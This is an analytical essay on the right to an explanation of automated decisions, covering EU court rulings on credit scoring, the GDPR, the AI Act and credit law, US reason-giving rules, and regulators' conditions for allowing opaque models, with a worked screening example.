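Some critics think a right to an explanation asks too much. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes an "institutional" objection that the right would demand far more transparency than people expect from service industries, public policy or even good science. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by the philosophy group MINT Research. Vredenburgh's argument partly answers the charge of a double standard because it applies to any opaque bureaucracy, with or without algorithms, but applying the right that widely also makes it harder to fulfil.

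In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the reasons for wanting a right to explanation call for something "difficult, if not impossible" to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Checking outcomes can reveal discrimination against a group, but it does less for a woman wrongly refused a loan, because the lender may treat her group fairly on average. Taylor's approach would still be better if explanations rarely helped people like her correct mistakes.

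Affected people may also not understand the explanations they receive. Huang and Grote cite Grote and Paulo's (2025) argument that interpreting explanations of algorithms correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people lack. Vredenburgh's free experts would help, and so might counterfactuals, since children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about what might have happened. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) suggests an institution similar to Vredenburgh's experts for credit scoring, in which a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies would produce the explanations.

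Other philosophers accept the duty to explain but doubt that self-advocacy alone justifies it. According to MINT Research, Seth Lazar argues that governing power must be widely known and open to challenge, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. On Lazar's view, an authority owes an explanation to the public as well as to the individual, so a private letter to each refused applicant would not be enough.

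### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits them only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires one or the person consents. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble, so scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to one.

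The first of two leading judgments on credit scores dealt with who makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a lender a negative assessment of a person identified in court papers as OQ, and the lender refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

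If the Court of Justice of the European Union had accepted this, the lender alone would have owed an explanation that only the agency could give. In December 2023 the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies. However, the Court did not determine how much information the person could demand, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out, so the dispute over SCHUFA's secret weights remained open.

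### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

The Court took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her, and lost in 2019. It still gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had received enough.

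The agency gave CK misleading information. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently reached the opposite result. A court-appointed expert concluded that the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account.

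The Court of Justice confirmed in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person understands which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

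The Court based its reasoning on the right to contest a decision. People cannot effectively challenge a decision if they don't understand why the company made it, so the explanation must make a challenge possible. The Court added that a complex calculation does not relieve the company of its duty to explain. A company may still use an opaque model under this ruling, but it cannot answer a request for an explanation by saying that nobody knows how the model works.

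Companies also can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

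Some earlier rulings required less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required companies to disclose only the overall weights that applied across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Disclosing only this would be hard to defend now, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of both the mechanism and the individual result. Bauer and colleagues think the right could in principle extend even to a model's learned parameters if they helped the person understand the result.

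### Three European rights compared

Two newer laws give people separate rights to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers consumer loans other than mortgages. Member states had to write it into national law by November 2025, and those laws have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, life and health insurance, and many decisions by public authorities.

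| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
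| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a scoring agency | The lender | The deployer |
| What the explanation covers | The logic involved, its significance and its expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Related rights | Human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision, under Article 22 | Human intervention, expressing a view, and a review of the assessment and the decision | None in the article itself |

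The most important practical difference between the three laws is when they apply. Under the GDPR, a lender can argue that a decision was not solely automated because an employee weighed the score against other evidence. Górski notes that this argument fails under the credit directive, which applies whenever automated processing is "involved". The AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part, if those decisions are based on the system's output.

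Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski therefore thinks it has no role in consumer credit, where the consumer credit directive already requires one. It matters more when a human official rejects a job application or benefits claim on the advice of a high-risk system. The article does not specify how much detail an explanation of "the main elements of the decision" must include. Metikoš and Ausloos argue in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* that many questions courts have faced under the GDPR will return under the AI Act.

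Under the AI Act's original timetable, affected people could have used Article 86 from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems count as high-risk, so people will probably struggle to use it before that date.

Whichever law applies, the organisation that owes the explanation may be unable to produce it. Jankov and Piernot (2026) observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that it often lacks the evidence needed to reconstruct the decision. A lender that buys scores from an agency would be wise to use the contract to secure access to that evidence before customers ask for explanations.

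### Explanations that comply without helping

A lender could formally meet these duties and still leave its customers confused, which Górski calls "regulatory fiction". An applicant who learns that age contributed 40% to a refusal still doesn't know what she can do now. In studies that Górski cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of common explanation methods. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but received passages of text with the most influential words highlighted.

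Górski's alternative, "justifiable AI", would give refused applicants the justification that Müller thinks they want. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and on Górski's view a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a score. It should state the facts of the application and the relevant law and contract terms, and argue from them to its decision, but it need not describe the model's calculations.

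A justification would give applicants something they could use, but a bank could write a persuasive one afterwards that had little to do with why its model refused the loan. A court can overturn a judge's decision if the stated reasons are inadequate, but most refused applicants never get to court. The Court of Justice also requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so a justification that ignores the model's calculation would not satisfy the GDPR. A bank would have to provide both a justification and an explanation of the calculation, and check that they agree.

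Lawyers and computer scientists have made little progress in agreeing on what counts as compliance. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed several current explanation methods to legal scholars and could not conclude that any of them complies with the GDPR. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues found that different areas of law need different things from an explanation and that current methods fall short, particularly on faithfulness. According to the blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic work meant to connect law and explanation methods fails to do so.

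*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal and machine reasoning are so different that rights to an explanation offer false reassurance. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more hopeful. It compares the properties of explanation methods with the Act's requirements and ranks the methods by their potential to comply. The ranking could help a deployer choose a method, but a method with the potential to comply may not help people challenge mistakes.

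### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods cannot show this, even when they are faithful to the model. The paper distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. Recourse treats the decision as correct, whereas someone who contests a loan refusal believes that she would have repaid the loan.

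Their argument depends on what makes a decision correct. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with details x repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the lender accepts. The lender should approve the loan if p(x) > τ. In practice, it has only the model's estimate of p(x), based on the details in its file. The decision can therefore be wrong because either the estimate or the file is inaccurate.

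Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that £30,100 would have been enough. She objects that two people who are so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, the model has misjudged one of them, but it may be the other one, whom it should also have refused. The counterfactual reveals a mistake somewhere close to her case without showing that her own refusal was a mistake. (Her objection may also fail. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old who is otherwise similar.)

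LIME provides even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan slightly raised an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If LIME's approximation is good enough, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near that applicant's case, but the error may be too small to change anyone's result. Most models make some errors, so a lender could admit this one and still stand by its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for Anchors, a method that finds a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

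They then describe three kinds of evidence that they think should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- Incorrect data. The file may contain a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name. If correcting it would change the result, the applicant has a strong case.
- Overruling evidence. The model may have left out something important. A student whom a detection system accuses of cheating can produce early drafts and handwritten notes.
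- Predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the person.

The third kind uses the same idea as Rudin's Rashomon set. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve her. At least 30% of the models are wrong about her, because 30 are wrong if she should be refused and 70 are wrong if she should be approved. In general, the share of models that are wrong about a person is at least that of the smaller group.

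This is a good reason to review the application, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The 30% describes the lender's whole process for producing models. If refusal is the right answer, a model that refused her was correct. They also acknowledge that training many models to the same standard could be a significant burden, and that applicants would have to explain why new evidence should change the result.

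Huang and Grote also find that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. If a lender's file wrongly records a missed payment, the nearest counterfactual may mention only income, leaving the applicant unaware of the mistake. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues want the same kind of access, and a right for people to see the data used about them and submit more.

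Much of this would work with an opaque model. A lender can show an applicant her file, rerun the model with a corrected entry, and consider a new document even if no one can read the model. An interpretable model makes the process easier because she can try out changes herself. The ability to correct mistakes, one part of Vredenburgh's argument, therefore does not by itself require an interpretable model. The argument that people should know the rules in advance and have a say in them is a stronger objection to opaque models.

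The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might be enough to explain the logic involved, while Freiesleben and colleagues say explanation methods alone do not satisfy the right to contest. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the Court also noted that a different part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data. Someone who uses both parts can look for incorrect entries and learn what would have changed the result. The right to express a view under Article 22 arguably lets them submit overruling evidence too. The GDPR's text is least clear about predictive multiplicity, which Freiesleben and colleagues derive from a recital on reducing errors.

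### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have long had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

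This duty applies even when lenders use complex models. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said that lenders may not use an algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but such guidance only interprets the law, and the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation.

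The American rule is stricter than the European ones because the lender must send its reasons, or at least tell the applicant how to get them, without waiting for a request. But it is also weaker, since "too much debt" is a complete answer under Regulation B even though it doesn't say how much less would have been enough. A lender with an opaque model must still identify the principal factors correctly. If it uses SHAP or a similar method to do so, any lack of faithfulness to the model is a legal problem because the letter may give the wrong reasons.

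The Constitution can give public employees similar protection. The Houston school district used a proprietary system called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The system's maker kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their own scores. They claimed that this violated their right to fair procedure, and in 2017 a federal court allowed the claim to go to trial. One of the court's concerns was that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, which gave the district a reason to leave known errors uncorrected.

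The Houston court did not order the company to reveal its method. It reasoned that if a public body's reliance on a secret algorithm makes fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the algorithm secret. The Court of Justice would instead have an authority or court examine the secret and decide how much to disclose. The Houston case settled later that year, before trial, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores could not be verified. The court had rejected a separate claim that the system was too irrational to use, so the teachers' success depended more on their inability to check the scores than on proof that the scores were bad.

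Courts have been more tolerant when a decision has other support. Górski cites Eric Loomis's case, in which a Wisconsin court accepted the use of COMPAS despite its secrecy because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. California is extending protection beyond credit and public employment. According to Bauer and colleagues, its new privacy regulations will require businesses that use automated decision-making to notify consumers beforehand and let them opt out and appeal.

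### When the public prefers accuracy

The moral argument and the law leave open how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer and colleagues (2021) put this question to two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester. The 36 jurors heard evidence and deliberated for five days. They compared three imaginary systems: one was 75% accurate and fully explained its decisions, another was 85% accurate and partly explained them, and the third was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

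The jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanations when AI was used to diagnose strokes or match donated kidneys to patients. They valued explanations at least as much as accuracy when it was used to shortlist job applicants or choose offenders for a rehabilitation programme. This difference fits Vredenburgh's argument fairly well. A stroke patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, but a rejected job applicant may want to dispute the decision or do better next time.

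*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Participants valued interpretability at every level of accuracy, and valued it more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions.

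The two sets of findings partly conflict. Jobs are scarce and matter a great deal, yet the jurors did not put accuracy first in recruitment. They had five days to hear evidence and argue, while people in a survey typically have a few minutes, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies asked about imagined systems, and people judging one may think more about the average case than about being refused by mistake.

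Explanations can also affect whether people use their right to appeal. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release on ResponseSource, reports that explaining how AI reaches decisions increased people's trust in AI-assisted court rulings and made them less inclined to appeal an unfavourable one. Fewer appeals would save time and distress if the rulings were correct, but if some were wrong, the explanation would have discouraged people from appealing when they had good reason to, and a right to explanation is meant to help those people.

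## Allowing an opaque model on conditions

Most regulators that have addressed the question allow opaque models, but not on the basis of accuracy alone. An organisation must show that the model brings a real benefit, that the explanation gap is tolerable for the intended use, and that other controls make up for the missing explanation. These controls, called compensating safeguards, can include extra testing, limits on use, closer monitoring and stronger human review.

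This conditional position draws on both sides of the philosophical dispute. Regulators agree with Rudin that an organisation should justify choosing an opaque model over a simpler one, and with London that good evidence of performance can be part of the justification. Most of what regulators have written is guidance rather than law, and they disagree about how much explanation a safeguard can replace.

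### Early substitutes for explanation

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission set out an early version of this approach in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In those cases, it wanted organisations to make the system traceable and auditable, and to be open about the system's capabilities and limits. The system as a whole still had to respect fundamental rights, and the need for explanation grew with the harm a wrong output could cause.

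The second edition of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, published in January 2020, suggests a more specific substitute. An organisation that cannot practicably explain a model can instead document that its results are repeatable, meaning that the model always gives the same answer to the same case. A lender could run 10,000 old applications through its model twice and look for any that changed from approval to refusal. This would catch software faults, unintended randomness and unannounced supplier updates.

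According to the framework itself, repeatability is not the same as explainability. Repeatable results can also be wrong. A model that had learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients would pass the test, because it would underestimate the danger to the same patients every time.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks for more. It wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, and is now reviewing it after Parliament changed data protection law in 2025. *Task 3*, the part on choosing a model, tells organisations to use a black box only if they have thoroughly considered its impacts and risks in advance, and have concluded that the intended use and their own resources allow them to use it responsibly. They also need explanation tools that are good enough for the field, reduce the system's risks to a reasonable degree,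 and give the people affected meaningful information about the reasons for a result.

The Singaporean framework allows testing in place of an explanation, whereas the ICO wants an explanation as well as the other precautions. That explanation would usually be post-hoc, so it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. The ICO acknowledges this and asks organisations to tell staff and affected people that post-hoc tools do not give a full picture of the model. This is honest, but telling an applicant that the reasons for her refusal are approximate does little to help her challenge it.

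The ICO's advice also depends on the data. If a system uses information about people's behaviour or social background, the organisation should favour an interpretable model and avoid black boxes, because of the risk of discrimination. The same goes for unconventional data such as readings from a phone's motion sensor. More complex models may be appropriate for biological or physical data when the purpose is to gain scientific insight or run a machine, such as a vehicle that has to recognise what is on the road. The ICO recognises that the most effective methods for images, speech and video are likely to be opaque.

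This is a sensible guide to the risk of discrimination, but a less reliable guide to hidden faults, because the misleading pattern about asthma came from medical data.

Some banks and insurers learn from opaque models without using them to make decisions about customers. According to the ICO, they make those decisions with an interpretable model and train an opaque "challenger" on the same data to see how much better it predicts and which combinations of factors the interpretable model has missed. They can then add those combinations to the interpretable model. If the challenger's results reach the staff who make decisions, the ICO expects the organisation to explain the challenger to the same standard as the main model.

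### Explainability waivers for banks and insurers

The ICO writes that the standards for justifying credit decisions "largely dictate" transparent systems. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would give lenders more freedom to use opaque models. Their paper for the Financial Stability Institute contains the most detailed case for allowing such models on conditions, but it is a proposal by four authors and does not necessarily represent the views of the Bank for International Settlements.

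Existing rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Financial supervisors already expect firms to rate their models by risk and to apply stricter requirements to the riskier ones. An opaque model that makes important decisions gets a high rating, so the firm is expected, among other things, to understand its logic and assess whether its design is sound. Dutch supervisors have pointed to a related problem with models that calculate a bank's capital. The rules require their results to be "plausible and intuitive", but an AI model's estimate can be unintuitive and still turn out to be better than a traditional model's.

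Pérez-Cruz and colleagues keep a default in favour of explanation. For decisions in critical activities, they suggest that supervisors could require inherently explainable models, or else explanation techniques that are informative enough, probably several at once. A modest first step, which they take from the European Banking Authority, is to make developers justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in a range of scenarios with substantially different inputs. The larger step is an "explainability waiver", which would let a firm use a model that falls short of the explainability standard for its use. They attach the following conditions and safeguards:

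- The model's performance must be "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of more traditional and simpler models.
- The explanation gap must be limited, and the supervisor should take into account how risky the use is.
- The firm, and outside testers too, could have to check frequently that the model's outputs are stable and repeatable.
- The firm could have to monitor the outputs continuously, to see whether they remain consistent as conditions change.
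- Circuit breakers, which are automatic mechanisms, can halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations.
- Where a fault could seriously harm consumers or the firm's own soundness, the firm could have to be ready to stop using the model rapidly once it finds a flaw.
- Models that calculate regulatory capital could face a stricter output floor, or supervisors could confine them to certain types of risk and exposure.

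Supervisors might also require better data governance, further risk controls and human oversight. Being ready to stop using a model is hard. For example, a lender that has retired its old scorecard and moved the staff who understood it cannot switch off the new model and still process applications the next day.

An output floor limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Banks must fund part of their business with their own capital so that they can absorb losses. Some may use internal models to calculate how much they need, and they benefit from a low result. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, sets the floor at 72.5% of the amount required by the standard formulas. If those formulas require £100 million across a bank's whole business and its own models require only £60 million, the bank must hold £72.5 million. A floor of, say, 85%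 for banks with opaque models would raise that to £85 million.

The floor limits the damage even if nobody notices that the model is wrong, whereas monitoring and human review help only if someone does. A hospital could do the same by letting an opaque model add patients to the list flagged by a readable score, but never remove any. The hospital would miss no more patients than with the readable score alone, but it would raise more false alarms.

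Insurance supervisors are more cautious about serious uses. In a 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could restrict complex systems to challenging and fine-tuning traditional models. If a system's risks are high, or the tools for explaining it are limited, insurers could use a simpler model instead. A system that is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person. But the association accepts guardrails and human oversight as complementary measures for highly complex systems that cannot be explained as fully as desired, and it wants insurers to document these measures.

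Some authorities do not let firms use opaque models bought from vendors, whatever the conditions. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms that a third-party model they do not fully understand is not fit for purpose. Japan's regulator, however, accepts that firms may have to validate such a model on the best information available. A bank operating in both countries could therefore find that it can use a vendor's model in Japan but not in the UAE.

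### Canada, the United States and Singapore

Three financial regulators issued guidance on these questions in 2025 and 2026. All three leave the decision to the firm and set expectations for how it should decide. None grants waivers of the kind Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, in which a supervisor excuses a firm from a fixed standard.

Canada comes closest to an explicit conditional rule. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, and its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, those responsible for a proposed model should consider at the outset how much explainability the use requires and whether "black box approaches" need alternative controls. A reviewer independent of the developers then assesses whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. The firm may approve a model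 with known weaknesses if it has measures in place to compensate for them, or if the model's stakeholders justify using it anyway.

Because of that "or", a firm can approve a weak model on the basis of a good argument, without any compensating safeguard. The stakeholders who supply the argument include the people who built the model and the business unit that wants it. However, OSFI wants a model's inherent risk, rather than the residual risk that remains after controls, to determine how intensively the firm reviews the model, how senior the approver must be and how closely staff monitor it. A bank therefore cannot add safeguards to an opaque lending model, declare it low-risk and so escape scrutiny of whether the safeguards work.

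American regulators treat opacity mainly as a question of evidence. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011. Validating a model includes assessing whether its design makes sense. For some models that means evaluating the theory behind them, but the agencies accept that for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. They do not ask a bank to show that an opaque model outperforms a readable one. Because a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, however, they want objective experts to challenge it, and those experts must have enough standing to force changes.

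The guidance also covers banks that urgently need to use a model before they have finished validating it. Sound practice in that case is to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and decide on controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is a form of conditional permission, but the bank is still expected to finish validating the model later, whereas an opaque model may never be fully explained.

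The agencies say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Lenders of any size still have a separate duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

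Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that they apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, and that firms can phase them in. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the part on oversight and risk management systems applies from October 2027, and controls over a model's life cycle are among the parts that follow in October 2028. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations as clear accountability, managing risk throughout the life cycle, managing the risks of third-party AI, and applying all of this in proportion to risk.

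The November 2025 draft dealt with explainability more directly. A firm would assess a system's risk by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The explainability required would depend on that assessment, how far the final decision relies on AI and the effect on customers, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary in *Singapore*. High-risk uses would need contingency plans. Under such a rule, a bank could explain very little if it used an opaque model to choose which customers receive a brochure, but would have to explain much more if the same model refused loans. The 2020 framework had offered repeatability as a substitute for explanation, while the draft adjusted how much explanation a firm had to give.

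| | Canada | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | All federally regulated financial institutions | Mainly banks with assets above $30 billion | All financial institutions |
| When it applies | From 1 May 2027 | Since 17 April 2026 | In phases, from 7 October 2027 to 7 October 2028 |
| Approach to opaque models | Approval despite weaknesses, with mitigants or a justification | Interpretability measures or benchmarking where evaluating the theory is impractical | In the 2025 draft, explainability according to risk, reliance on AI and effect on customers |
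| Generative AI | Not excluded | Excluded | Included |

### The conditions in order

Regulators mostly list their conditions without ranking them, but the order matters. An organisation that begins with safeguards can talk itself into almost any model, because there is always another control to add. Asking the questions that could end the matter first also saves work. Put together, the conditions give a test of six steps:

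1. Find out what explanation the law and the use require, and for whom. If the model cannot supply an explanation that the law demands, reject it, however accurate it is.
2. Build the best readable model you can from the same data, and compare the two on cases like those the system will meet. If the opaque model has no clear advantage, use the readable one.
3. Describe the explanation gap that remains for each audience, and ask how much harm a fault could do while it stayed hidden. If the gap is wide and the harm serious, use the readable model or give the opaque one a smaller role, such as challenger.
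4. For each part of the gap, name a safeguard and the kind of fault it would reveal or contain. "Human oversight" is not an answer until somebody has said what the reviewer can see and change.
5. Estimate whether the benefit survives the faults that the safeguards would miss or catch late.
6. Have someone who neither built the model nor asked for it make the decision, set the limits on its use and name the result that would end it. Repeat the test when the model, its use or the people it is applied to change, or when a better readable model appears.

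Rudin makes a stronger case than the regulators for the comparison in the second step. The regulators mostly ask for a comparison with whatever simpler models are available, which for eCART would be NEWS.

The fifth step is the one that official texts say least about. Some simple arithmetic shows why it deserves more attention.

### A worked example from screening

A hypothetical programme screens 100,000 people a year for a disease that 1,000 of them have. The best readable model finds 800 of the 1,000, and an opaque model finds 840, which is 40 more people a year.

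Suppose, though, that the opaque model may contain a hidden fault which its builders would have noticed in a readable one. It might depend on a type of scanner that some clinics are about to replace. Let p be the probability that the fault exists. If it does, it costs 200 detections a year from the first day until somebody finds and repairs it after t years, where t is at most 1. The expected gain over the first year is then

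net gain = 40 − 200pt

With p = 0.3, the result is 40 − 60 = −20 if a fault lasts the whole year, and 40 − 15 = +25 if staff catch it within three months.

| Probability of a fault | Found after 3 months | Found after 6 months | Lasts all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +35 | +30 | +20 |
| 0.3 | +25 | +10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | +15 | −10 | −60 |

The opaque model breaks even when pt = 0.2. If p = 0.3, it at least breaks even when the hospital finds the fault within eight months. If p is below 0.2, it comes out ahead even when the fault lasts all year. The opaque model can therefore be the right choice for a hospital with good monitoring and the wrong one for a hospital without it, even though both have seen the same accuracy figures.

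These figures are averages, and no hospital will get the average result. With p = 0.3 and a fault that lasts all year, there is a 70% chance of finding 40 more people than the readable model would and a 30% chance of finding 160 fewer. Catching the fault after three months reduces the shortfall from 160 to 10. Over three years, however, if any fault takes one year to find, the expected gain is 120 − 60 = 60 people, provided the repair works and no new fault appears.

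p is a guess, because nobody can know the probability of an undiscovered fault. The hospital has more influence over t, but that influence is limited. If a missed cancer is discovered only when the patient develops symptoms two years later, comparing predictions with outcomes cannot reveal the fault in three months. The hospital would need a faster check, such as having specialists examine a random sample of the people the model has cleared.

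The formula counts only detections, so it also omits false positives among the 99,000 healthy people screened. If the readable model wrongly flags 5% of them and the opaque model 6%, the opaque model sends another 990 healthy people for follow-up tests, about 25 for each additional case it detects. That may be acceptable if the follow-up is a quick blood test but may not be if it is a biopsy.

Adding up detections hides who bears the harm. The 40 additional detections might be spread across the population while the fault affects only one group, such as patients at the clinics with new scanners. Even if staff find the fault within three months, 50 of these patients will have gone undetected, and an expected gain of 25 detections across the population does not justify that harm to them.

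The readable model may also have faults. Suppose it has a 20% chance of a fault that would lose as many detections per year, but its readers find it in three months. Its expected loss is then 200 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 10 detections, so every figure in the table shifts by 10 in the opaque model's favor. A fault that lasts all year with p = 0.3 would give −10 instead of −20. Omitting the readable model's faults overstates the case against opaque models, while omitting the resources that safeguards require, such as specialists' time, understates it.

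Finally, the formula cannot account for a duty to give reasons. A lender could adapt it to count good loans, but no number of good loans would excuse giving rejected applicants the wrong reasons. The legal question therefore comes first in the test.

### Who decides what is good enough

Critics can fairly object that the central terms of the conditional position are undefined. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not say how much better "significantly better" is. Statisticians use the phrase for a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, and with enough cases even a trivial difference qualifies. In the screening example, suppose the opaque model finds 100 ill people whom the readable one misses, and misses 60 whom the readable one finds. The difference is 40, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 65. The opaque model is almost certainly better, but if its true advantage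 is only 15, a fault with a probability of 0.3 cancels it after three months, instead of the eight months it would take with an advantage of 40.

No regulator could set one figure for every use, because finding 40 more cases of a fatal disease matters more than finding 40 more cases of a mild one. An organisation can still set its own figure. It should do so before seeing the results, as researchers do in clinical trials, or it will be tempted to call any improvement significant. The lower end of the plausible range for the improvement should meet that figure.

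The models that most need a waiver are those that people can explain least, and these may also have the largest advantage. A strict reading of the limited-gap requirement would exclude them and confine waivers to models that nearly met the standard anyway, while a loose reading would leave the requirement with little force. Nobody has a unit for measuring the gap, so supervisors and firms could disagree about its size, and neither could prove the other wrong.

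In practice, the firm is usually the first to decide what standard of explanation applies, how far its model falls short and whether its safeguards are adequate, and it profits from a favourable answer. To counter this, OSFI and the Federal Reserve both ask for reviewers who are independent of the developers. Such reviewers help catch a developer's blind spots, but they often work for the same firm. Outside supervisors could correct a generous assessment if they had the expertise, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues concede that authorities will have to train their staff to understand what firms submit.

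The firm's idea of harm may also be narrower than the public's. OSFI and the Federal Reserve define model risk by its adverse financial effects, which for OSFI include damage to the institution's reputation. A creditworthy applicant who is wrongly refused a loan may lose a house, which is a much greater harm than the little interest the bank forgoes. OSFI lists the impact on customers among the factors in a model's risk rating, which gives Canadian firms a reason to consider it, but a firm could satisfy much of this guidance while mainly protecting its own interests.

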